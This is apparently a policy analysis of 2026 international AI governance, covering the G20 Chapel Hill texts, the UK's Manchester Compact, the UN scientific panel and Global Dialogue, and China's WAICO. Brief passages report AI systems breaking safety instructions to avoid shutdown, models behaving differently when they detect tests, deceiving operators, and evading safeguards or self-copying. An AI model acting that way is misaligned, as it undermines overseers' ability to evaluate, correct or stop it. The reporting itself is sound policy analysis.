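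American aims at the meeting largely matched those of the biggest AI companies, nearly all of them American, according to Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026), a Reuters story. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk of SpaceX all took part. Huang told reporters that governments should regulate "practical and actual harm" and leave companies responsible for developing the technology safely. This advice works well for harms that are small and frequent enough to learn from, but it offers little protection against the severe risks that governments described at Bletchley Park and Seoul, which they hoped to address before any harm occurred.

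The US government was less settled on the matter at home. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) reported that the White House had finished, but not published, a framework for reviewing some frontier models before release. Officials were also debating whether to create an AI regulator, the kind of institution the United States was asking other countries not to build. It would be modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers police their own industry under government supervision.

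Canada had signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. The ministers reached consensus on the second day, but what they agreed does not include the American request. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), a Bloomberg story, described the principles adopted at Chapel Hill as a call to avoid new regulatory bodies, but neither the principles nor the ministerial statement contains such a clause. Ministers expressed only a preference for using existing rules, so a government could still create an AI regulator without contradicting anything it accepted there.

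### The ministerial statement

The G20 (2026) statement has an introduction followed by six pillars. In the introduction, ministers express general support for emerging technologies and, where appropriate, for "sector-specific, risk-based approaches". They end it with the statement's most consequential sentence, which asks each government to write its own policies and to "preserve national sovereignty" over how it governs new technology, though they leave room for international discussions.

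| Pillar | What ministers agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-innovation policy | Rules should be proportionate and adaptable; members draw on the Carolina Principles | Each member's actual rules |
| Opportunity and prosperity | Governments try out AI in public services, measure the results and expand what works | Any duty on the companies that supply the systems |
| Technical workforce | Training, apprenticeships and AI education, with voluntary help from companies | Money and targets |
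| Intellectual property | More study of how existing law applies to AI; members settle copyright questions through their own legal processes | Whether developers need consent to train on protected work |
| Standards | Standards should not create needless trade barriers; members advance the science of measuring AI | Who should write the standards |
| Supply chains | Voluntary sharing of non-sensitive data on production; action on "unnecessary" requirements to store data locally | Which requirements are unnecessary |

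Ministers acknowledged the 2019 AI Principles in the second pillar of their statement, but they dropped most of the Johannesburg list. The statement uses "fundamental freedoms" where the leaders had written "human rights", and it does not mention human oversight of AI or the United Nations. "Safety" appears once, in a passage about comparing test data between trading partners.

In the fifth pillar, ministers affirmed that consumers will decide which AI models best meet their needs "through free market competition". Customers can judge a model's usefulness and price, but they can't tell from using it whether it would help a stranger build a weapon, so competition is a poor check on harms to people other than the buyer.

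The G20 (2026) also produced a companion text on skills, the AI Prosperity Objectives. It has nine aims, including more apprenticeships and age-appropriate AI lessons, and relies on voluntary support from companies and universities.

### The Carolina Principles, clause by clause

The G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) consists of 24 aims in three groups, which follow a technology from the laboratory to everyday use. It never mentions AI, although newspapers described it as an AI accord. Ministers wrote the principles for emerging technologies in general, to be applied "in a flexible manner".

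The seven aims on research are mostly about funding, and few governments would object to them. Under them, governments should combine public and private finance, provide research infrastructure, cut paperwork for grants, consult companies and universities on priorities, and fund basic science in ways that attract private investors. They should also help publicly funded inventions reach the market and share useful results from projects that have ended.

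Eight more aims deal with testing and early sales. Governments should offer regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings where a company can try a product with some rules suspended, and use what they learn there to write better regulations. They should also:

- pay for results where ordinary funding does not produce a breakthrough;
- provide places to test products in realistic conditions, drawing on "voluntary, market-driven, and industry-led standards";
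- speed up permits for pilot projects;
- give early adopters clear guidelines;
- use public purchasing to create a market;
- connect researchers with companies.

The stated reason for faster permits is that supervised environments carry lower risk. That holds for a delivery drone over an empty field, but it is less certain for an advanced AI model. A test environment contains the risk only if the model stays inside it, and ministers in Seoul had said such a model might evade safeguards or copy itself.

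The aims that bear on regulation are among the last nine, which concern adoption. Under these aims, governments should apply existing rules for each sector where appropriate and focus new regulation on "novel considerations" that existing law cannot adequately address. They should make the route to approval clear and predictable, prefer standards that specify results to those that specify methods, and update rules that no longer fit the technology. When weighing a rule, they should consider what would be lost by delaying or forgoing a useful product. The other adoption aims cover infrastructure, digital literacy and training, and voluntary cooperation between countries.

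The clause on new regulation is looser than it may look. Kratsios had planned to tell ministers that countries signing up would "reserve new regulation for novel considerations", according to a Reuters report on GDN Online. The agreed text uses "focus" instead of "reserve", which is slightly softer, though he may only have been summarizing. He gave large-scale drone delivery as an example of when new rules are needed, because aviation law was not designed for it, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). Someone who wants to regulate frontier models could make the same argument, since no older law was designed for software that might deceive its operators.

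A government could also cite the clause on updating rules either to relax a requirement that has become pointless or to tighten one that is too weak for a more capable model. The clause on delay is more one-sided. Under it, officials are to count the benefits lost by waiting, and no matching clause covers the harm from releasing something too early, although the aims mention risk in several other places.

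### The American argument and China's

The case for the principles is that governments keep treating each invention as a new legal problem, though most of the problems are familiar. Kratsios argued that flexible policy would raise growth. Lutnick said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) that the agreement gives entrepreneurs "the confidence to invest in their ideas".

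This is persuasive for many uses of AI. For example, a medicines regulator is better placed than a new AI agency to judge software that recommends doses. But the approach leaves a gap for general-purpose models, which developers train before anyone knows whether a hospital, a bank or a criminal will use them. No sector's regulator is responsible for the models at that stage.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, welcomed the talk of innovation but also wanted governments to prepare together for threats such as recent attacks by rogue AI models. Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026) reported her view that the two sides often end up addressing the same safety concerns despite their different starting points. The EU could accept the Chapel Hill texts without giving anything up, because a clause on national sovereignty protects its AI Act from American criticism just as well as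 it protects the United States from international rules.

China took a different position on who should write technical standards. Jiang Chenghua, a vice-minister of commerce, told the meeting that China supports the UN as the main channel for setting them, according to Yicai. Much of this work now happens outside the UN, in bodies where companies and national standards organisations draft the standards. Moving it to the UN would give more weight to governments, including those of developing countries. Jiang also argued for open-source AI and a global governance system with broad support.

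The ministers agreed to neither China's nor the United States' main institutional demand. They endorsed international standards without naming the UN, and they left out the American objection to new oversight bodies. China could still accept the result, because it is not binding and China remains free to make the same case at the UN. Lutnick said that "all 20 countries" had agreed, although South Africa had not been invited.

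Finance ministers and central bankers in the G20's finance track were more cautious when they met the same week in Asheville, also in North Carolina. They backed investment in AI but called for responsible innovation and financial stability, according to CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards* (2026). The chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system for the G20, had told them that cyberattacks using AI were the most immediate threat to that system.

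### Plans for Miami

The leaders are due to meet on 14 and 15 December 2026 at Trump's golf resort in Doral, near Miami. The United States plans to present the Carolina Principles to them for formal adoption. On 4 December a Russian ambassador, Marat Berdyev, said the draft declaration was well advanced but disagreements remained, particularly on trade (РИА Новости, *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД*, 2026). Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov will lead the Russian delegation (Волков, *Саммит G20 во Флориде 14-15 декабря 2026. Обновляется*, 2026).

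Berdyev did not mention a dispute over AI. Ministers have already agreed the principles, so the most likely obstacle is a disagreement over trade that leaves the summit without a joint declaration. The principles would then remain a ministers' text, which is no less binding than a leaders' text but would lack the prominence Washington wants.

### The Manchester Compact

The United Kingdom wants to use its G20 year for almost the opposite purpose. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement on AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set out a plan for a "Manchester Compact", under the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. It has four guardrails:

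- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public are informed.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

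Alongside the plan, Burnham warned that AI development might soon need little or no human involvement, and that systems could then improve themselves in ways that people do not fully understand and might not be able to control. This process is called recursive self-improvement. Burnham based the warning on recent talks with the heads of AI companies and on information from Britain's AI Security Institute, which had described growing risks in a letter to Burnham. Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter that day.

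If the warning is right, the first guardrail is the most important and the hardest to turn into a rule. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that people understand a system, so governments can't require it the way they can require a company to report an incident within a set number of hours. The guardrails also set no penalty and don't specify who does the checking or at what level of capability duties begin. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the Miami summit, and these may fill some of the gaps.

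Burnham has also decided that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The announcement of 30 November promises a cybersecurity law, a cabinet committee on AI and £500 million for purposes that include testing frontier models, but no AI bill. Common principles would spare companies from meeting different duties in Britain and elsewhere. But leaders would not approve a compact until the Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, almost a year after Burnham called for urgent agreement, and any British bill that waited for them would come even later. Parliament could instead pass a domestic law without other countries' agreement, and Britain could then offer it as a model.

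A more basic objection is that the compact needs both the United States and China. Either can block a G20 text, and most frontier developers are in their territory, so an agreement without them would not cover most of the companies it is meant for. Burnham has admitted that building a regime both accept will not be easy, according to a report in The Economist relayed by the Russian state agency 俄罗斯卫星通讯社 in *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026).

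The Chapel Hill texts show where resistance would come from. The United States wanted no new oversight bodies and secured a sentence on national sovereignty, and both are hard to reconcile with international checks on developers. China wants the UN at the centre and may dislike a compact that relies on a British institute's expertise. Chinese officials might also ask who the independent experts are and whether Americans would be among those inspecting Chinese laboratories.

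There are some reasons to think an agreement is possible. Both governments endorsed the warning of catastrophic harm at Bletchley Park, and their presidents discussed AI in November 2026. The White House's unpublished review framework suggests that Washington objects less to testing models than to letting an international body do it. An agreement under which each country tests its own developers' models against a shared standard would fit the sovereignty language that every delegation accepted at Chapel Hill. But it would depend on governments being strict with companies they hope will beat foreign rivals.

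If consensus fails, Britain could publish the compact as a chair's statement or invite willing countries to sign it, as an AI summit host would. Either option would preserve stronger wording, but the compact would do little to constrain an American developer unless the signatories backed it with their own laws.

### Do members keep their promises?

The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto scores members on how fully they carry out their leaders' commitments. Its analysts counted 174 commitments from the 2024 Rio summit and chose 13 priority ones to assess. For each, they search public information for what every member has done, then give +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failing to comply or acting against the commitment. They average the scores and convert the average into a percentage by adding one and halving the result. A score of 50% means partial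 compliance on average, and 0% means that every member failed to comply.

G20 members averaged +0.40, or 70%, for compliance across the 13 commitments in the G20 Research Group's *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025). The commitment closest to AI, on the transparency of digital platforms, scored +0.57, or 79%. That was up from +0.10, or 55%, in the *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur 2025), which covered the first six months and gave the United States −1.

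These marks are respectable, but they are weak evidence that the G20 changes what governments do about AI. A government may earn a +1 for a rule that covers platforms rather than frontier models, or for a law it would have passed anyway. Vague commitments, such as aiming to "consider the opportunity cost" of a regulation, are also easier to meet. The Manchester Compact's guardrail on incidents could be a better test if Britain can persuade the other members to accept a deadline for reporting them.

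## The UN dialogue and its scientific panel

The UN's two AI bodies, the Global Dialogue and the UN Scientific Panel, can inform governments but not bind them. Both rely partly on donors, and the General Assembly may reconsider both in the session that opens in September 2027.

### What resolution 79/325 created

UN members promised the dialogue and the panel in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on technology policy that they adopted in September 2024. They took almost another year to settle the design, in resolution 79/325, the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, so even the United States, which objected strongly six months later, let it pass.

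The panel's members serve for three years in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments or employers. Each year they review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, publish one summary report and present it at the Global Dialogue. They can also publish shorter briefs on particular subjects. They update the Assembly up to twice a year.

Each Dialogue lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. It takes place alongside an existing UN conference to save money and travel. The resolution lists seven subjects for discussion, including safe and trustworthy systems, capacity gaps, human rights and open-source software. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each meeting.

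The Assembly asked the panel for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel can therefore describe what is known about outside testing of AI models, but it can't tell governments to require it. The panel also won't set rules or enforce standards, according to *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* from UNRIC, the UN's information office for Western Europe.

Neither body may deal with military AI, so the panel left autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse out of its first report. This boundary is awkward to apply to general-purpose models, since an army, a criminal and a hospital could all use the same one.

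### Choosing the 40 experts

While negotiating the resolution, governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel. Developing countries wanted governments to give it some administrative guidance and have a larger role in nominating experts, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Under the compromise, governments could nominate candidates, but the Secretary-General held an open call and recommended a single list of 40 for the Assembly to appoint.

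There were more than 2,600 candidates for the panel, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The resolution excluded UN employees, allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, and required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. The 40 members chosen come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States.

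In February 2026 the United States asked for a vote on the list, which the Assembly would probably otherwise have approved without one. The list passed by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote.

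The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The delegate argued that the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Neither body can regulate, so the objection makes more sense as a worry about what they might become. Other institutions can also draw on scientific findings when they write rules.

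Ukraine supported the panel but complained that the expert nominated by Russia had a potential conflict of interest because of links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Most American allies who spoke were positive about the panel. Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea were among the countries that supported the EU's statement welcoming it.

China asked the new members to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The United Kingdom asked them to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

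### What governments and others wanted from the Dialogue

Six months of consultations before the first Dialogue produced more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing, reported that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

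These rankings come from people and organisations that chose to write in, so they are not a survey of world opinion. But they fit the UN's membership, since most member states have no frontier AI developer.

The two priorities also overlap more than the rankings suggest. The panel later found that AI models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. To find such failures, a government needs its own testers and tests in its own languages. Helping a government acquire these would count as both capacity-building and safety work.

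### Two days in Geneva

The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026 at Palexpo, also the venue for the 2027 AI summit. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, chaired it. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers, over 1,000 organisations and more than 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives 4,200 people and more than 170 countries.

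Secretary-General António Guterres opened the meeting by calling for a global system of AI governance. He proposed a pledge on child safety and wanted all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. He also renewed a call for controls on autonomous weapons, a subject outside the Dialogue's mandate.

The panel then presented its report, and governments and other participants gave general statements before dividing into sessions on four themes:

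- the opportunities and wider implications of AI, from economics to language;
- bridging AI divides, through capacity-building, access and digital foundations;
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including ways to make different countries' rules work together;
- human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight.

The last working session, "Dialogue of Dialogues", brought governments and other participants together for 90 minutes to discuss what had emerged from the themes, according to the programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The session's name reflects a larger aim of connecting existing AI initiatives without replacing them.

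*Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), an analysis from the London think tank Chatham House, judged that this approach cannot counter American and Chinese dominance of AI. It could still strengthen other countries' collective position if they used it to link their initiatives, agree on minimum safety standards and make their technical systems compatible. That would take much work between the yearly meetings, and one session could do little more than identify what to connect.

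### American, European and G77 positions

The United States took part despite its vote in February, but at a lower level than many other countries. Its speaker was Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science and technology office. Tanner and colleagues summarised her speech as an argument for AI adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty.

Roberto Viola of the European Commission delivered the European Union's statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). He described the EU's approach as "human-centric and grounded in international human rights law" and defended its rules as a way to build the trust people need before they will use AI. He also warned of a "race to the bottom" in which developers pursue technical advances whatever the consequences. But much of the speech was about growth, including Europe's plans for large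 computing centres and its "AI-first approach" to industry.

The Group of 77 and China is the UN's main negotiating bloc of developing countries. Its statement in Geneva did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. At the February vote, Uruguay had set out the bloc's main demand, for international frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance.

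The other statements don't suggest a split between rich and poor countries. Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights either, but Australia and Uruguay did, and Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77. Leaving the phrase out of a short speech is also weak evidence of opposition, since every government had let the Assembly list human rights among the Dialogue's subjects.

The three scholars concluded that human rights could not serve as the shared starting point for the Dialogue. They thought universal access to AI, together with the ability to govern the terms of that access, was more promising because it recurred across the statements and could lead to commitments.

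### A summary instead of a declaration

López and Tammsaar wrote up the outcome as a co-chairs' summary, which governments did not have to approve. It identifies four areas of "emerging convergence", as set out in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital technology office:

- AI holds promise for development if governments weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
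- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, and closing them takes investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to bring people together.

Safety had its own theme and was the first choice of most groups outside government, but it is not one of the four areas. The closest wording is the reference to weighing risks. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups wanted the summary to include prohibitions on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse, but the four areas contain no prohibitions.

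Unlike a G20 text, a summary of this kind doesn't need consensus, but no government has agreed to it. A diplomat who quotes it to another government can show what two ambassadors heard in Geneva, but not what that government accepted.

### What the panel found

The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The panel first met in March 2026 and finished its preliminary report in only about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, takes six to seven years over each assessment, which leaves time for extensive review of the drafts.

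The central problem that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described is an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they make important decisions about AI, but they may get it too late to act. For example, the best score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The length of some software tasks that AI agents could complete was doubling every four to seven months.

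Outsiders can't measure these systems well, which is part of the difficulty. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly receive the results that developers choose to share. The panel concluded that assurance of safety therefore "largely depends on developer goodwill". Some models can also detect tests and may behave differently during them.

AI agents make this worse because they act with little supervision. The panel found no reliable method for controlling highly autonomous systems and no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions. In laboratory experiments, some systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel warned that the gap between capabilities and risk management could lead to catastrophic outcomes. The New Delhi summit's declaration, issued five months earlier, had left out this concern.

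The panel's figures show why so many governments worry about depending on others. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters (large groups of linked chips), China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. These shares are based on where the machines are, which may not be where their owners are based, and they exclude any clusters unknown to outsiders.

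The two leading countries were closer in the number of notable models they built. American institutions produced 59 in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and everyone else 13. China built more than half as many as the United States with a fifth of the computing power in those clusters. Private firms built 91% of all the models, so companies make many decisions about safeguards and release internally.

The panel argued that access to AI is only part of the divide between countries. A government can buy a foreign model and still have no influence over its safeguards or how well it works locally. According to the UN's trade and development body, 118 countries, most in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance.

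One result of this imbalance is that developers build and test AI for only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages people speak. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The panel did not consider AI ready for such high-stakes uses without proper adaptation and testing in the local language.

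Other findings concern harm that is already happening. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. Researchers have also linked chatbots that flatter users and reinforce their beliefs to severe mental health incidents, including deaths.

The panel was less certain about the economy. Employment had fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel could not say whether productivity gains on individual tasks will lead to faster growth. Evidence on governance was also limited. The panel found more than 40 types of instrument in use, from laws to voluntary codes, but people rarely measure whether they work.

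### No recommendations

Tanner and colleagues reported that Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's work. The resolution left them little choice, but there is a good argument for leaving recommendations out. Governments that disagree about regulation can still use the same account of the facts, and those that dislike a finding have one less excuse to dismiss it.

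In practice the panel came close to giving advice. It wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that agentic AI "demands action". It also described a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists. A reader could fairly take all three statements as recommendations, although none is an instruction to a particular government to pass a particular law.

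### Is the panel independent?

The most detailed criticism came two days after the presentation, when Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had not shown how it protects its independence from governments, companies and donors. They stressed that they had no evidence of improper influence. Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism does not come from an opponent of the idea.

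One concern was that the panel named its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, but did not say how much each gave or on what conditions. The report also contains no declarations of members' interests, partly because the resolution requires members to disclose conflicts but does not require anyone to publish them.

Tucker and colleagues also objected to how the panel handled disagreement. The report presents a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full, but readers can't see which points were disputed or why. They thought this fit poorly with the panel's mandate to document disagreement as well as agreement. They also noted that the panel warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own models but draws on similar evidence for its claims about AI's progress.

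They were less convincing in arguing that the panel gave too much space to advanced AI and catastrophic risk, and too little to the inequalities and harms of existing systems. Only two of the panel's eight main findings are chiefly about measuring and controlling advanced AI. The others cover subjects such as concentration, language, disinformation and human rights. Readers could still judge the balance better if the panel published its method for choosing subjects.

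The panel defends its independence in its report. Members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, and the panel had full discretion over the content. The UN University employs the staff who helped with drafting, but they answer to the panel on substance.

These protections help, but they don't resolve the questions about donors' conditions or members' interests. The panel's secretariat sits in the UN's digital technology office, which has its own policies to promote, so the passage about a UN-based platform looks awkward even if the members reached that view independently. Tucker and colleagues proposed clearly separating the panel from the secretariat, pooling its funding, publishing declarations of interest and setting rules for when members must withdraw from a discussion.

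### AI for Good and the WSIS Forum

The Dialogue took place in Geneva in the same week as two older events, both organised by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology. The AI for Good Global Summit, which began in 2017, ran from 7 to 10 July and drew a record number of visitors, according to Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva* (2026). It combines an exhibition of practical uses of AI with technical work on standards, testing and security. A Chinese state research academy launched an initiative at the summit for organisations worldwide to share methods of evaluating models.

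The summit also hosted the first meeting of the AI for Good Global Commission, which has about 44 members. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce and ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin had launched it on 2 July. Its members include heads of state and government from countries such as Estonia, Nigeria and Singapore, heads of UN agencies, and senior executives such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

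Its stated priority is to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. The companies have money, equipment and expertise that a UN agency lacks, so their involvement may well be useful. But they would also profit from new customers, and the commission gives them regular access to leaders who may have to regulate them. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argued more generally that the panel's warnings about concentrated power are in tension with the rest of the UN's work on AI.

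The WSIS Forum, held from 6 to 10 July this year, is named after the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process on digital development that dates from the early 2000s. It covers more than AI, including internet access, digital skills and connections for refugees. ITU runs it with UNESCO and the UN's development and trade bodies. In December 2025 the General Assembly reaffirmed it as the main place where governments and others follow up on the summit's goals. This year's participants worked on better indicators and a two-year reporting cycle.

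Holding the events together saved travel, but AI for Good opened on the Dialogue's second day and the WSIS Forum overlapped with both. Governments with large delegations could divide the work, while those that sent one official had to miss some sessions.

### How long the two bodies will last

The next Dialogue is on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Its co-chairs, appointed in October, are Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. They have a harder task than their predecessors because, besides writing a summary, they must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. Governments would then have a text they had accepted themselves, although the resolution does not make it binding.

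Those understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when governments may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. The Dialogue's future is less secure than the panel's. The resolution describes the Dialogue as annual but makes arrangements only for 2026 and 2027, which participants in the Brookings discussion took to mean that it has a mandate for just one more meeting. The panel's members serve until February 2029, though the same review could change their instructions before then.

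The UN will also have a new Secretary-General by the New York meeting, because Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. Guterres chose the panel's members, championed both bodies and proposed a global fund for AI. His successor must still staff both bodies, but could give AI less attention or try harder to win over the US government.

Funding may be the tightest limit on both bodies. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources", meaning with staff and funds the UN already has for other work. It encouraged governments, companies and foundations to pay for the rest, including travel for people from developing countries. The panel's secretariat acknowledged that the panel could not have done its work without its four donors. The Assembly could reduce that dependence by finding money for the panel in the UN's regular budget, but the United States, which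 owes the largest share of that budget, opposes the panel.

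## Groupings led by the United States or China, and talks between the two

The United States and China both belong to the G20 and the UN, but each has also started groupings in which the other has no say. In May 2026, the two countries agreed to resume talks about AI.

### Why large powers start their own forums

The founder of a forum chooses whom to invite and writes the text they are asked to sign. A government that dislikes the text can stay away, but it can't stop others from signing. This helped the United States in 2026. In June it found 34 partners willing to sign a statement in favour of "pro-growth" regulation, but at Chapel Hill in September it could not get the G20 to oppose new oversight bodies.

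China's reasons are less obvious, since developing countries hold most UN votes and share many of China's priorities. But the UN's AI bodies have little money and can only inform governments. An organisation in Shanghai could run training programmes and introduce members to Chinese suppliers without waiting for the General Assembly to approve a mandate or budget.

The founder's rival, however, had no part in the text and has little reason to follow it. Such a forum therefore suits aims that friendly countries can achieve among themselves, such as securing chip supplies or training officials. It is much less suited to limiting frontier models, because the rival's developers would be free to keep building them.

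### WAICO, from proposal to treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025 at the World AI Conference, a yearly trade fair and policy meeting in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping promoted it that November at a summit of Pacific economies in South Korea, where the United States skipped the leaders' session. By June 2026 the Chinese government was stepping up preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reported that no country had formally announced it would join until 29 signed the agreement on 16 July.

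The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed the deputy prime ministers of Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan among those who signed. According to Fudan University, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica joined two weeks later. That brings the total to 37, one fewer than China's official count.

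A week after the ceremony, participants in a Brookings discussion said that WAICO had no Western members and few African ones, according to Tanner and colleagues. But more than a third of the first 29 signatories were African, as were three of the next eight. The participants also described the launch as more an exercise in optics than a set of clear commitments, which is better supported. The foreign ministry's account of the agreement lists broad aims, such as international cooperation and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI for everyone's benefit, but includes no promise of a specific amount of money or computing power for any member.

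RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists three functions for WAICO: harmonising technical standards, making systems from different countries work together, and supporting open-source AI. Of the three, China already has the most to offer on open-source AI. Participants in the Brookings discussion suggested that Chinese companies had done more for poorer countries' capacity by releasing open models than Chinese diplomats had through formal commitments. Developers anywhere can download and adapt these models, whether or not their government has joined any international grouping.

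China's foreign ministry said in November that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the global South, Xinhua reported. Until WAICO has a budget and working staff, other governments can't tell whether it will provide serious help or mainly hold a yearly ceremony.

China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance but has founded a separate organisation, WAICO. It says the two are compatible. The agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, and CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, presented the proposal as a way to "practice multilateralism" and a response to the global South's call to close the digital divide. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, which lent some support to China's account.

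But the agreement also calls WAICO "independent", so it does not answer to the General Assembly. Technical standards will be a good test of its relationship with the UN. China told G20 ministers in September that the UN should be the main channel for setting them. WAICO will reinforce that position if it helps its members adopt standards written at the UN, but if it writes its own, it will compete with the UN agencies that China says it supports.

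The signing took place on the eve of the 2026 World AI Conference, which ran from 17 to 20 July and featured more than 140 forums and over 300 new products. At the conference, Xi announced that WAICO had been established. China's economic planning agency also released a collection of successful AI projects from more than 20 countries and an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing and security. Visiting ministers could meet suppliers as well as conduct diplomacy, which the UN's Global Dialogue could not offer on its own.

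### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Partnership

The main American grouping, Pax Silica, aims to secure the physical supply chains that AI depends on. Frontier models need advanced chips, the chips need specialised machines and refined minerals, and data centres need a great deal of electricity. A country that dominates any of these stages can cut other countries off. The US State Department launched Pax Silica, a name modelled on Pax Romana, on 12 December 2025. According to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, the department called it American AI diplomacy at its best, with coalitions that would shape markets and advance national interests.

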